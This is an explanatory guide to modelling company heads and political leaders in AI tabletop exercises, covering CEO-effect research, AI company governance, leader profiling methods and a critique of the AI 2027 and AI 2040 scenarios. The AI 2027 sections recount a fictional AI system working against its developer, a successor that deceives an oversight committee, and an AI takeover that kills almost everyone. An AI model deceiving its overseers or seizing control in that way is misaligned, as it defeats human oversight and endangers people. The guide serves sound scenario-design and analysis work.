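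Researchers later scored industries for discretion on a seven-point scale, using experts' ratings and features such as spending on research. Computers scored 6.62 and natural gas pipelines 2.01. When Hambrick and Quigley divided companies by these scores, their method attributed 28% of the variance in profits to heads in low-discretion industries, 35% in the middle group and 42% in high-discretion industries. They treated this order as proof that their method works, so it can't also be independent proof of the theory. The multilevel model also attributes the largest share to heads in high-discretion industries, but it puts the middle group lowest, at 16%.

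*Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, 2005) found that companies with more powerful heads had more variable stock returns. An exercise with a powerful founder should therefore allow for unusually good and unusually bad outcomes, rather than assume that more discretion leads to better results.

AI companies have some of the features that give a head freedom, such as fast growth and heavy research. But experts associate expensive plant and equipment with little freedom, and AI companies now need enormous data centres. A head who has to raise billions for them must keep investors willing to provide the money.

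### Who can stop the head of an AI company?

Company documents show who holds formal power, and four leading companies differ sharply.

| Company | Who controls the board | Main formal check on the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, through a majority of votes | None that can outvote him |
| Alphabet | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through a majority of votes | The founders and the board |
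| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | The board, and a safety committee that can halt a release |
| Anthropic | A trust with the right to elect most directors | The board |

Zuckerberg is chairman and chief executive of Meta. His special shares carry ten votes each, and he holds about 61% of the votes, according to Meta's 2025 proxy statement. Directors can advise him against a launch, but he can replace them. At Alphabet, the founders hold a majority of the votes, while the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, owns very little of the company. Demis Hassabis, who runs Alphabet's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, reports to Pichai. If a role sheet lets Hassabis defy Alphabet, its writer therefore needs to explain how he could do so.

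OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. This legal status helps protect directors who put safety ahead of profit, but seldom requires them to do so.

When OpenAI adopted its current structure in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation owned about 26% of the business and Microsoft about 27%. The Foundation can appoint and remove directors regardless of its stake, and under the terms that Delaware's attorney general published, its safety committee can halt a release. This check is less independent than it looks because the two boards began with nearly the same members. Formal authority is also limited when staff are hard to replace. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, after most employees threatened to leave.

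The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. They could use the directors they appoint to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, over a decision about safety. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

The companies also differ in how they are funded. Meta and Alphabet can pay for much of their AI work out of advertising profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic rely on outside investors, some of whom also supply their computing power. An investor with no board seat can still refuse to join the next funding round, which may worry a chief executive more than a vote would. Shareholdings change with each round, so a role sheet should include the date of any shareholding figures.

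These checks work at different speeds and in different directions. A board can meet the same evening, and an employee can leak a test result in minutes, but an investor may have to wait months for the next funding round. OpenAI's safety committee can block a launch but cannot order one. A chief executive there who wants to delay faces pressure mainly from investors, customers and rivals, while one who wants to hurry also has to get past the committee.

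### From profits to dangerous decisions

These studies measured profit, investment or debt over several years, not a decision like the one at Halden. A head who makes one disastrous choice in a decade of ordinary ones may barely affect those figures. Even if a study finds no effect of company heads on profits, they could still have a large effect on whether a dangerous system is released.

The evidence is mixed on whether leaders matter more for choices they make directly than for results that also depend on markets. In support, AOM Insights' *The CEO Effect* (2023) reports that chief executives account for nearly a third of the variance in how companies handle social responsibility, and Berry and Fowler found that governors affect state revenue but not employment. But Berry and Fowler's test found no significant effect of company heads on investment or debt, which they control fairly directly,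 and football coaches did not differ much in how often their teams passed the ball.

The way boards select chief executives is another reason to expect a difference. Boards have long experience of choosing people who can run a profitable company, which may be why company heads seem to differ little on profits. They have little experience of judging how a candidate would respond to an ambiguous warning about an AI system. Two candidates with equally good business records could disagree completely about what to do in response.

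The samples also exclude some of the most relevant people. Fitza, and later Quigley and Graffin, dropped every company that had only one head during the study period, because nobody can separate that person's effect from the company's. Meta and Anthropic have each had one chief executive since their founding, so both would be left out.

So for Halden, the designer has to start from the decision rather than an average CEO effect. If the board must approve the launch and meets on Thursday, the directors need role sheets too. If the chief executive can launch alone, the designer should vary the chief executive between runs, as with the president.

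## Building a profile of a leader from the public record

A designer who varies Halden's chief executive between runs has to decide what each version believes and how it behaves. If the exercise features a real company head, those choices need evidence. Executives are too busy to take personality tests for an exercise, so the designer can instead use assessment at a distance, inferring a leader's beliefs or traits from speeches, interviews and past decisions. Political psychologists have developed two methods that turn a leader's words into scores, while intelligence agencies have relied more on written case studies.

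### Operational code analysis

A leader's operational code is their beliefs about how politics works and how to get results in it. *The Operational Code of the Politburo* (Leites, 1951), a RAND study of the Soviet leadership, introduced the idea. *The "Operational Code"* (George, 1967) turned it into a set of questions researchers could ask about any leader.

Some of these questions are philosophical. Does the leader see politics as mainly harmony or mainly conflict, and do they expect to achieve their basic aims? How far do they think people can predict and control events, and how much do they attribute to chance? The rest are about action: which strategy and tactics the leader prefers, which tools they find useful, how they handle risk, and when they think it best to act.

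Readers can easily disagree when they answer such questions by close reading. In *Presidential Operational Codes and Foreign Policy Conflicts in the Post-Cold War World*, Walker, Schafer and Young (1999) instead counted verbs in a sample of 12 speeches by George H. W. Bush and eight by Bill Clinton, each at least 1,500 words long. For every verb, a coder noted whether the subject was the speaker's own side ("I", "we", "the United States") or someone else. The coder then scored the verb from −3 to +3, based on whether it was hostile or cooperative and whether it described words or deeds. Coders trained for about six hours, until they agreed 90% of the time.

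Here is how the coding would work for ten statements by Joan Petrie, the fictional founder of Halden.

| Statement | Category | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "We gave universities free access to our model." | Reward | +3 |
| "We shared our test results with the government." | Reward | +3 |
| "We will publish our safety tests." | Promise | +2 |
| "We will pay for outside testers." | Promise | +2 |
| "I support a national safety institute." | Support | +1 |
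| "We urge Congress to fund it." | Appeal | +1 |
| "I applaud the engineers who raised concerns." | Support | +1 |
| "We oppose the state's licensing bill." | Oppose | −1 |
| "We will sue anyone who copies our model." | Threaten | −2 |
| "We cut off a customer who broke our rules." | Punish | −3 |

The leader's preferred approach is

(cooperative self-references − conflictual self-references) / all self-references

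which for Petrie is (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4. The index runs from −1, for a leader who describes only hostile actions by their own side, to +1 for one who describes only cooperative actions. A second index measures intensity. It takes the average score, here 0.7, and divides it by 3 to put it on the same scale, which gives 0.23. Petrie does worse on this index because three of her friendly statements are only expressions of support, while one of her hostile ones is an actual punishment.

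Ten statements are far too few for a real profile. If a coder read one of the cooperative statements as hostile, the first index would fall from 0.4 to 0.2.

More seriously, neither number helps much with Friday's launch, because the method sorts behaviour towards other people into cooperation and conflict. That suits relations between states, but a statement like "we will launch on Friday" is neither. A designer can make the numbers a little more useful by separately scoring Petrie's statements about rivals, regulators and her own safety staff, since she may be generous to governments and ruthless with competitors.

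### Leadership trait analysis

Margaret Hermann, an American political scientist, developed leadership trait analysis to measure a leader's personality as well as their beliefs. She prefers interviews to speeches because leaders get less help from speechwriters when answering unexpected questions. She recommends at least 50 answers of 100 words or more, from different years, on different subjects and to different audiences. A coder, or more often now a computer program, then scores seven traits.

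| Trait | What the coder looks for |
|---|---|
| Belief in ability to control events | Verbs describing action by the leader or their group |
| Need for power | Verbs describing attempts to influence or control others |
| Conceptual complexity | Tentative words ("possibly") compared with absolute ones ("certainly") |
| Self-confidence | Uses of "I" and "my" that present the speaker as in charge or deserving credit |
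| Task focus | Words about getting work done compared with words about people's feelings |
| Distrust of others | References to outsiders that express doubt or suspicion |
| In-group bias | References to the leader's own group that praise it or stress its strength |

Each score is a proportion. Suppose Petrie's interviews contain 90 tentative words and 210 absolute ones. Her conceptual complexity is 90/300, or 0.30. That figure means little until the researcher compares it with other leaders' scores. If those average 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.10, Petrie is two standard deviations below average and probably sees most questions in either-or terms.

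Hermann then interprets the traits in combination. Leaders who score high on both need for power and belief that they can control events tend to challenge the limits on their authority. Leaders whose complexity is high relative to their self-confidence tend to be open to new information. These combinations are more useful for Halden than the operational code because they bear on whether Petrie would listen to her testers or try to get round her board.

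Counting the words a leader uses can also correct an impression based on the leader's manner. In the Los Angeles Times' *The Mind Behind Hussein* (1990), Hermann gives the example of a leader who bellows and pounds the table while choosing words that suggest a willingness to compromise.

### The CIA's profiles of Begin and Sadat

In August 1978, President Jimmy Carter was preparing to host Menachem Begin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt at Camp David, and asked the CIA to brief him thoroughly on their personalities. Jerrold Post, a psychiatrist who had founded the CIA centre that profiled foreign leaders, describes the agency's method in *Personality Profiles in Support of the Camp David Summit* (1979).

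His analysts had been studying Sadat since early 1977. They used secret reports and published biographies, but learned most by interviewing American officials who had negotiated with him, because official reports seldom recorded how a leader behaved in person. Few American officials knew Begin, so the analysts relied on his two memoirs. In one, he describes arguing with his Soviet jailers about details of the Soviet legal code.

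The profiles portrayed Sadat as a self-styled grand strategist who hated detail and was increasingly preoccupied with his place in history, which the analysts called his "Nobel Prize complex". They described Begin as precise, legalistic and increasingly rigid. A further paper discussed the problems of negotiating with both at once. It included practical observations, such as that Henry Kissinger had often got past technical disputes with Sadat by appealing to his long-range goals. The CIA's director sent Carter the first profiles on 24 August, with a covering note that promised more within a week (Turner, 1978, *Personality Profiles of Sadat and Begin*).

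The summit lasted 13 days and led to a peace treaty the following year. Carter said afterwards that he "wouldn't change a word" of the profiles. This is good evidence that they described the two men well, although the remark was reported by Post, who was not a neutral source.

It is harder to tell whether the profiles affected the result, because the political pressures on the two leaders supported the same prediction. According to CIA's *President Carter and the Role of Intelligence in the Camp David Accords* (2013), Sadat needed progress in the talks to relieve discontent at home, while Begin's domestic position gave him little reason to reach an agreement. An analyst who knew nothing about either man's personality could have predicted that Sadat would be more flexible. The Times of Israel's *CIA declassifies Camp David Accords intelligence* reports that Carter later said the intelligence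 had persuaded him to aim for a full treaty, but he was talking about a large collection of documents, and the profiles were only part of it.

An exercise set in the future may profile someone who never becomes the leader. Post recounts that in the spring of 1977, Carter asked for a profile of Shimon Peres, whom most people expected to become Israel's next prime minister. The analysts were still on their first draft when Begin won the election.

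### Post's profile of Saddam Hussein

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, commentators called the Iraqi president, Saddam Hussein, a madman. Post (1990), who had left government by then, told a congressional committee in *Explaining Saddam* that this was wrong, and that it was dangerous because officials who think a leader is mad will stop trying to predict him. He described Saddam as a "judicious political calculator" whose main aim was to survive in power.

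The profile relied on Saddam's record over 22 years. Post saw a pattern in which Saddam pursued a goal ruthlessly, reversed course when the pursuit did him too much harm, and tried again later. He also thought Saddam was badly informed, because his advisers were too frightened to contradict him. Post therefore forecast that Saddam would leave Kuwait only if he believed both that he would lose power by staying and that he could leave with his power and dignity intact.

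Saddam let the United Nations deadline of 15 January 1991 pass. The American-led coalition began bombing within two days and drove his army out of Kuwait six weeks later. He accepted the ceasefire terms and stayed in power until 2003.

Some of the profile holds up well. Saddam did not choose martyrdom, and he did not use chemical weapons against the coalition, as a madman might have. But the main forecast is almost impossible to judge right or wrong. Post could explain Saddam's decision to stay in Kuwait by saying that he saw no honourable way out, and could have explained a withdrawal by saying that he saw one. In September, Post had told the Los Angeles Times he was "reasonably persuaded" that Saddam did not want conflict, which may have been true even though war followed. A designer who wants to learn from a profile should attach a probability to a dated event, such as a 30% chance of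 withdrawal by 15 January.

Readers can also like a convincing profile even when it is hard to test. In *A Review of The Psychological Assessment of Political Leaders*, Herrington (2003) praised the profile of Saddam Hussein in Post's edited book but found the book's statistical chapters mostly unhelpful.

### Do public statements reveal private beliefs?

Both scoring methods depend on a leader's public words reflecting what they think. Researchers can check this only for the few leaders whose private conversations are on record.

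In *When Public Statements Reveal Private Beliefs*, Renshon (2009) compared John F. Kennedy's operational code in public and in private, and found that the public version was a reasonable guide to the private one. But the match may be weakest in a crisis, when it matters most. Similar coding of records from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 suggests that Kennedy was belligerent in private at first.

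Saddam Hussein's private words can also be compared with his public ones, because American forces found thousands of recordings of his meetings and telephone calls after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Researchers compared 58,000 words of his private talk with 330,000 words of his public speeches and interviews. They scored four characteristics across all subjects, then separately for his statements about the United States, Iran and Israel, which made 16 comparisons. In 13 of them, the public and private scores fell on the same side of the average for world leaders. About eight would have done so by chance if the scores were unrelated.

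That is encouraging, although the 16 comparisons overlap, so they provide less evidence than 16 independent ones would. But Saddam expressed more nuanced views in private, where he described the United States as less hostile, and Iraq's own approach as more aggressive, than he did in public. Someone who relied on his speeches would have slightly underestimated his readiness for conflict.

We can't learn much from either case about prepared speeches by company heads. Kennedy and Saddam spoke mainly about rival states, where their public and private interests often coincided. When Petrie talks about the safety of her own product, she needs to reassure customers and protect a launch.

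### How well do profiles predict decisions?

Even an accurate account of someone's beliefs may not predict what they do. Walker and colleagues compared the two presidents' codes with American behaviour in four conflicts: Panama and the Persian Gulf under Bush, and Haiti and Bosnia under Clinton. Bush's beliefs were less cooperative and less flexible than Clinton's. The presidents' beliefs had more influence on policy when the United States held a strong position and had no vital interests at stake, which fits the general view that personality matters most when circumstances leave room for it. But four conflicts under two presidents can't establish this, especially as the presidents' average profiles were very similar.

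Most work of this kind also explains decisions a leader has already made, and a researcher who knows what the leader did can usually find a trait to match. In *Profiling the President*, for example, White applied both scoring methods to Donald Trump to explain his nationalist foreign policy.

An average score may reveal little about a single major decision. Dyson (2017) used operational code analysis to ask whether Vladimir Putin was a rogue leader, and placed him mostly in the mainstream of world leaders, with some tendency towards violence. Five years later, Putin launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Leaders with ordinary scores have started wars before, so the invasion does not refute the profile, but an exercise that treated him as an ordinary leader would have missed the most important possibility.

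Hermann has reported that her trait scores agree closely with the judgements of people who had dealt with the leaders, which is evidence that the scores describe the leaders accurately. Proper tests of whether profiles predict leaders' decisions are very rare. Researchers would need to publish profiles in advance, use them to forecast specific decisions, and compare the accuracy of those forecasts with that of forecasts based only on the leader's office and situation.

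### Profiles of AI company heads

As of October 2026, there seems to be no published operational code or leadership trait profile of the head of a leading AI company. Journalists and biographers have written about these people at length, so the raw material exists. Systematic scoring is missing, as is any test of whether the scores predict decisions.

The closest research concerns an earlier generation of technology executives. In *It's All About Me*, Chatterjee and Hambrick (2007) estimated the narcissism of 111 chief executives of computer hardware and software companies from 1992 to 2004. They used the size of the chief executive's photograph in the annual report, their prominence in press releases, their use of "I" in interviews, and their pay relative to the next best-paid executive. Companies with more narcissistic chief executives made more and larger acquisitions and had more extreme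 results, but did no better or worse on average.

The study suggests that public traces can indicate something about a leader's taste for bold action, but one of its measures, how often the leader says "I", is doubtful. Carey and colleagues (2015), in *Narcissism and the Use of Personal Pronouns Revisited*, tested more than 4,800 people and found almost no relationship between narcissism and use of the word. This finding also weakens Post's argument that a sharp rise in Sadat's use of "I" was a sign of his growing self-regard.

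Software has greatly reduced the work of coding a leader's statements. War on the Rocks describes how computer algorithms now classify a leader's statements about themselves and others as hostile or cooperative, and a language model could presumably score every interview an AI company head has given. A researcher would still need a comparison group of other company heads, because product launches and earnings calls sound very different from speeches by prime ministers. The researcher should also remove names and other clues before scoring, because a language model that recognises a famous speaker may score their reputation instead of the text. The CIA has built chatbots that imitate foreign leaders, and these raise a similar problem.

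### Problems with a company head's public record

Because several people write a president's speeches, Walker and colleagues treat the result as the operational code of the whole administration. The same approach would be reasonable for a blog post that Halden's lawyers and publicists have rewritten in Petrie's name. The post shows what Halden wants people to think it believes, which is useful for modelling the company but weak evidence about Petrie. Long unscripted interviews are better evidence about her, and accounts from people who have worked with her may be better still, provided the designer allows for their grudges and loyalties.

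The audience for a statement matters as much as its author. If Petrie tells investors that Halden will move faster than anyone else and tells regulators that it will stop at the first sign of danger, averaging the two would make her look like a moderate, which she may not be. A designer can compare what she says to different audiences in the same month. Statements that risk displeasing her audience deserve more weight, so a promise of caution to impatient investors is more informative than the same promise to a worried senator.

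Leaders also change their public positions. In May 2023, Sam Altman urged a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems. Two years later, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. He may have learned something, or his company's interests or the politics may have changed. A profile that pools all his statements would hide the shift, so each piece of evidence on a role sheet needs a date. Shaw (2003), in *Saddam Hussein*, had to rely on old evidence, using Saddam's statements from the 1990 crisis to address questions about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war.

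Sometimes there is no earlier evidence of a coming change. The political scientist Betty Glad told the Los Angeles Times that nobody can always tell what is coming by looking at the past. The newspaper gave the example of a Soviet leader's sudden decision to help end the Cold War.

Psychiatric diagnosis adds a further problem. The Los Angeles Times' *TV and the Gulf War* reports that Post concluded Saddam had "malignant narcissism", a combination of boundless ambition, lack of conscience, aggression and paranoia, though he acknowledged that he had never met him in his consulting room. The American Psychiatric Association has held since 1973 that psychiatrists should not offer a professional opinion on public figures without examining them and getting their permission. Designers who are not psychiatrists have even less basis for a diagnosis. A diagnosis could also damage a living person's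 reputation, and it gives a player little guidance, because "She is a narcissist" could justify almost any decision about the launch. A statement such as "She has twice launched on the announced date after her testers asked for more time" is more useful to the player, and critics can check it.

Accounts of a leader's early life need the same caution. In his 1990 testimony, Post said that Saddam left home at ten because his family refused to educate him. In a later account from the History News Network, Saddam left at eight or nine after his stepfather abused him, and Post traced his adult personality to the resulting "wounded self". Both accounts describe the same ruthless adult, which suggests that the childhood story contributed little to the profile.

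A single dramatic episode from adult life can mislead in the same way. When OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman, it said he had not been consistently candid with it, yet most of the staff sided with him. A designer could use those few days to portray either a deceptive chief executive or one who inspires great loyalty. But the staff also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares. Before giving a leader a trait based on one episode, a designer should look for the same behaviour in a different year and under different incentives. If there is none, the trait is a guess, and the exercise should include another version of the leader without it.

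## Writing leaders into a scenario

A scenario writer has to turn a profile of what a leader tends to do into one decision on one day. The writer also has to settle what the leader knows by then and who is putting pressure on them. For example, *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows several leaders month by month to a single vote, then continues the story from both possible results.

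The team wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and scrapped the whole draft and started again many times. The story drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The team aimed to predict events, but it considers its forecast much less well grounded for the period after 2026, when the leaders in the story make most of their important decisions.

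### The president, the company head and the General Secretary

The leading American company in the story is called OpenBrain, and its main Chinese rival is DeepCent. None of the leaders has a name.

| Leader | Motives | Information | Pressures |
|---|---|---|---|
| American president | To stay ahead of China while keeping control of AI | Briefings, including one on an early version of an OpenBrain system | Advisers from the technology industry, defence officials, a public that dislikes AI |
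| Head of OpenBrain | To beat China and American rivals | The safety team's findings, which are worrying but inconclusive | DeepCent's progress, the White House, the safety team |
| Chinese General Secretary | To build up manufacturing, and later to avoid losing the race | Reports from spies inside OpenBrain, until the last one is caught | Hawks in his party, a shortage of advanced chips |

The General Secretary is the most developed of the three, because he has a preference and acts against it. He has long wanted China to concentrate on making physical goods, and he distrusts software companies. In mid-2026 the hawks persuade him that he can no longer ignore AI, and he starts to nationalise Chinese AI research. Another General Secretary might have moved a year earlier.

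The president mostly reacts to what other people bring him. In February 2027 a staff member gives him a memo with options ranging from business as usual to nationalising OpenBrain. His advisers from the technology industry tell him that nationalisation would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", so he only adds some security requirements, and Chinese spies steal the company's best system soon afterwards. By August he has begun to worry that the AI systems may be flattering him to betray him later. AI Futures Project explains this worry by saying that all politicians are used to such treatment, so it doesn't show how this president differs from the person he beat.

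The story gives the head of OpenBrain no history and no stated beliefs about AI. His motives are the same as the company's, and for most of the story "OpenBrain" acts as a single body. The story separates what he thinks from what he says only once, just before the vote.

### The Oversight Committee's vote

By September 2027, OpenBrain depends on a system called Agent-4 for most of its research. The safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company and asks to stop using it until they know more. The evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is two months behind.

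In October someone leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas and foreign governments demand a pause. The pace of AI progress frightens the White House, which also worries that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful. It considers replacing the company's head with someone it trusts, but drops the idea when employees protest. Instead it amends its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee, on which "several" government employees sit alongside the company's leaders.

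AI Futures Project doesn't give the number of officials, but the vote implies ten voting members. If seven of them work for OpenBrain, the company can outvote the government on everything, but if only five do, it needs at least one official to win.

The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are now happening in weeks, that the project relies on a system that may be misaligned, and that continuing to trust it carries a serious chance of an AI takeover. Other researchers and executives reply that nobody has proved anything. They argue that a slowdown would give up America's lead unless the government attacked the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty, both of which they think are unlikely. The head of OpenBrain then "feigns neutrality" and suggests a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while the company continues at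 almost full speed.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The AI Futures Project gives no reason for the vote. The most natural guess is that the compromise won over the wavering members, since OpenBrain afterwards announces extra safety measures much like the ones its head proposed.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, to slow down, because of public pressure and the members' own fears of misalignment. But the leak, the subpoenas and the frightened officials all appear before the story splits, so both endings share them. They make a vote to slow down believable without explaining why the committee votes that way in only one ending.

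The real explanation is how the team wrote the story. The team says it wrote the race ending first, because that seemed most plausible, then returned to the same point and looked for the likeliest route to a future in which humans stay in control. It therefore chose the result of the second vote to reach a particular kind of ending. The team is open about this, but the matching 6–4 scores could easily give readers the impression that the two results were equally likely.

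Two members would have to change sides to turn one result into the other. If only one did, the vote would be 5–5, and the story includes no rule for ties. Suppose a tie means that OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4. Each of the six members in the slowdown ending's majority is then pivotal, meaning that their vote changes the collective decision, given how the others vote. Nobody is pivotal in the race ending, because one defector from the majority would produce a tie and Agent-4 would stay in use. To judge how likely the slowdown is, a reader would need to know about the least committed of the six members who vote for it, but the story describes none of the six.

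### What the two endings change

After the race vote, OpenBrain's systems build a successor that deceives the committee. In November 2027 China's General Secretary offers the United States unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. He fears that America could use AI to overthrow his government, and Chinese researchers have convinced him that misalignment is a real danger. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why he would stop when he is winning, and he nods in agreement. The race continues, and by the middle of 2030 the AI has killed almost everyone.

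After the slowdown vote, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, who find enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. In a footnote, AI Futures Project adds that this evidence was enough for OpenBrain's leaders, but that most people would have needed far less. This strong assumption about the leaders' character is easy to miss.

OpenBrain loses its lead because of the delay. The president recovers it by persuading the heads of rival American companies to let their AI projects close and to join OpenBrain. An enlarged committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials now controls the most powerful AI in the country. In February 2028 the president has another chance to seek a deal with China, and he again decides to race. This time his AI systems are on his side. The two countries eventually reach a treaty, and his vice president wins the next election.

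The president makes much the same choice in both endings, but he can trust the AIs advising him in only one of them. Another president might have accepted the General Secretary's offer in November 2027, which could have prevented the catastrophe even after the race vote. This may be the point in the scenario where a different leader would matter most, but the story doesn't branch there.

In this ending, the slowdown vote saves people only because the outside researchers also succeed, the heads of the rival companies cooperate, and nobody uses the AI to seize power. AI Futures Project credits the outcome partly to luck and to "virtuous people winning power struggles". To take an invented figure, if each of those three developments had a 70% chance, a vote to slow down would lead to this ending only about a third of the time.

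The passage on seizing power gives more detail about motives than the account of the vote does. A few people in the project fantasise about taking over the world and find respectable reasons for doing so. An executive tells himself he must act before the president makes the AI loyal to the presidency, and the president would tell himself he must act before an unelected executive takes control of it. Some hold back because they have scruples, and others because they fear their allies or the AI would betray them. Only the scruples depend on good character, so a reader who thinks the scenario is too kind to powerful people can remove them and ask whether mutual suspicion would be enough to hold people back.

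AI Futures Project leaves open whether the committee ever gives up its power. However, in their introduction to an interview about the team's work, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez and Cox describe the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

### A plan that needs wise leaders

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the same team released in July 2026, requires far more of the American president. The team simply assumes that the president is wise, but other countries, as Astral Codex Ten explains, still try to thwart America whenever they would benefit.

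China's leaders therefore need a selfish reason to accept the deal that delays superintelligence. They are losing the race and share some of the American worries about AI, so an enforced tie is an improvement for them. Neither side has to trust the other, because each sends inspectors to the other's data centres. The team estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to become a decisive threat.

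This cleverly reduces how much depends on the leaders' characters, but it can't remove every judgement. Although inspectors can count chips, somebody still has to decide whether to stop when a safety test gives an ambiguous result. That question divided the Oversight Committee.

The plan also needs more than one good president. A president who took office in January 2029 would have to leave by January 2037, about three years before superintelligence arrives. Astral Codex Ten mentions that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. The precedent is worse than it sounds, because the United States left the agreement under a new president whose opponent in the election had supported it.

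In the plan, voters and politicians keep choosing well because trustworthy AI forecasters show them where each policy would lead. Astral Codex Ten calls this explanation the team's "excuse". But the most capable AI advisers arrive in the 2030s, after the deal, so they can't be the reason a president proposes it.

### The objections to Plan A

A reader's comment on AI Futures Project's announcement sets out the two main political objections. The first is that the plan assumes politicians will, by about 2028, share the project's view that there is a race to superintelligence and that AI policy is therefore inseparable from policy towards China. The commenter thinks most politicians treat AI and China as separate subjects, and points out that American foreign policy has often focused on other countries even though China is the bigger challenge. Someone in *ai 2040 plan a thread*, a discussion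 on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly doubts that a document with so many strange ideas could persuade a policymaker.

The second objection is that a president who did accept the argument might take over the AI companies. The government arguably has the legal power to do so, the companies are unpopular, and candidates competing to sound tough on AI would be drawn to a takeover as the simplest proposal. The commenter argues that a president who believes superintelligence is coming would not leave it in private hands, while one who doesn't believe it has no reason to make a deal with China.

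Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads AI Futures Project, responded to the charge of being unrealistic by telling Axios it was "still good to recommend what would actually be good", even to an audience that probably won't listen. In an online discussion, the team similarly said that Plan S, a stricter alternative that would halt AI development for longer, might be better than Plan A. The team was also open to even tougher restrictions if there were the political will for them.

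That is a fair reply to the first objection. A recommendation can be right even if nobody follows it, although readers then shouldn't treat the plan as evidence of what a president is likely to do. But the reply doesn't answer the second objection, because a president who takes over the companies has listened to the warning and drawn a different conclusion.

The dilemma is too simple, because a president could fear superintelligence and still leave private companies to build it. The advisers in *AI 2027* give a reason to do so, which is that a takeover might ruin what makes the companies productive. Yet in that scenario's slowdown ending, the president uses emergency powers to shut down the AI projects of five American companies, with their leaders' consent. AI Futures Project evidently considers something close to a takeover plausible, so it deserves a branch in the later plan as well.

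### Changing one assumption at a time

*AI 2027* and *AI 2040* differ in so many ways that readers can learn little about the effect of a wiser president by comparing them. The team controlled the differences more carefully in another follow-up to *AI 2027*, about AI systems that compete with each other. That scenario changes two main assumptions, keeps the original timeline and lists the smaller differences.

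Keeping the timeline fixed matters because the effects of extra time can be mistaken for good leadership. A president with three more years to understand a warning will probably respond to it better, whatever their character. The list of smaller differences lets readers check whether one of them might have caused the new outcome.

Changing two assumptions at once still leaves some doubt about which one mattered. To separate their effects, a writer needs four versions of the story: the original, two with one change each, and one with both changes. For Halden, the two assumptions could be the patience of the company's head and the size of the company's lead. A writer might expect the four versions to turn out as follows.

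| | Rival eight weeks behind | Rival a year behind |
|---|---|---|
| Patient head | Launches on Friday | Delays |
| Impatient head | Launches on Friday | Launches on Friday |

In this example, the choice of leader matters only when Halden has a long lead. Someone might write just two stories, one with an impatient leader and a short lead, and the other with a patient leader and a long lead. Halden would launch in the first and delay in the second. The writer might well credit the delay to the leader's patience, although a patient leader would also have launched if the rival had been close.

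The four results are still the writer's judgements, but the table lets critics identify which ones they disagree with.

### Scenarios without characters

The Centre for Future Generations built its five futures around drivers (broad forces such as the speed of AI progress) rather than characters. It constructed the scenarios using a systematic method, then revised them based on its own staff's assessments and structured feedback from independent experts. It also consulted people working on other scenarios, including *AI 2027*.

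A writer could use drivers for Halden by choosing three levels for how far behind the rival is and two for how strong the safety evidence is, which gives six combinations. The writer then drops any that make no sense or add nothing, and describes what happens in the rest.

Driver-based scenarios cover a wide range of futures without requiring anyone to guess the psychology of a leader who may have left office by then. They also keep one memorable villain from distracting readers from the larger forces. However, nobody in them has to make a decision. Such a scenario can include a future in which companies ignore warnings, but it won't show how ten people, some of them frightened, could persuade themselves to do so.

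A writer can combine the two approaches by treating the leader as one more driver. Pairing each of the six Halden combinations with a patient and an impatient leader gives 12, and the writer can then develop characters only for those where the two leaders would act differently.

### Naming or disguising the leaders

An invented company such as OpenBrain could stand for any of several real ones, but it is harder to disguise a leader whose office only one person holds. Xi Jinping has been General Secretary since 2012, so many readers will assume that a General Secretary who distrusts software companies is him, even if the scenario doesn't name him. But leaving out his name lets the writer portray him without supporting evidence.

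The people portrayed in a scenario may also read it. Axios reports that JD Vance, the American vice president, read *AI 2027*, in which the sitting vice president wins the 2028 election in one ending. Thinly disguising the characters may make it easier for officials to discuss such a story without defending themselves, but it may also let them assume that the unflattering parts are about someone else.

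An invented company raises a different problem because it blends real companies with very different controls on their leaders. OpenBrain's board appears mainly in a comparison between the staff, who can barely follow their AI systems, and the board, which can barely follow the company. The board plays no part in the decision about Agent-4. That might be realistic for Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg can outvote everyone else, but it is less believable for a company whose directors can dismiss the chief executive. A writer who disguises a company should still say who can overrule its leader.

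*AI 2027* also includes a good compromise, using some real evidence for the motives of its invented characters. AI Futures Project cites an email from court records in which Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned against a structure that would let one person become a dictator. The email supports the idea that people in AI companies have long worried about one of them seizing power. Readers can check it without having to decide who the head of OpenBrain is meant to be.

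### Stating the assumption so that readers can reject it

A committee can make a scenario more realistic, since many real decisions need several people to agree. It can also hide the reasoning, as the unexplained 6–4 votes do. A few sentences about the least certain member of the majority would be enough to fix this. If Halden's board votes 3–2 to launch, for example, the writer could explain that Ruth Dunmore votes in favour because she thinks the rival will go ahead anyway, and that she would change her vote if the rival agreed to wait. Readers who doubt that a director would think this way then have a specific claim to dispute.

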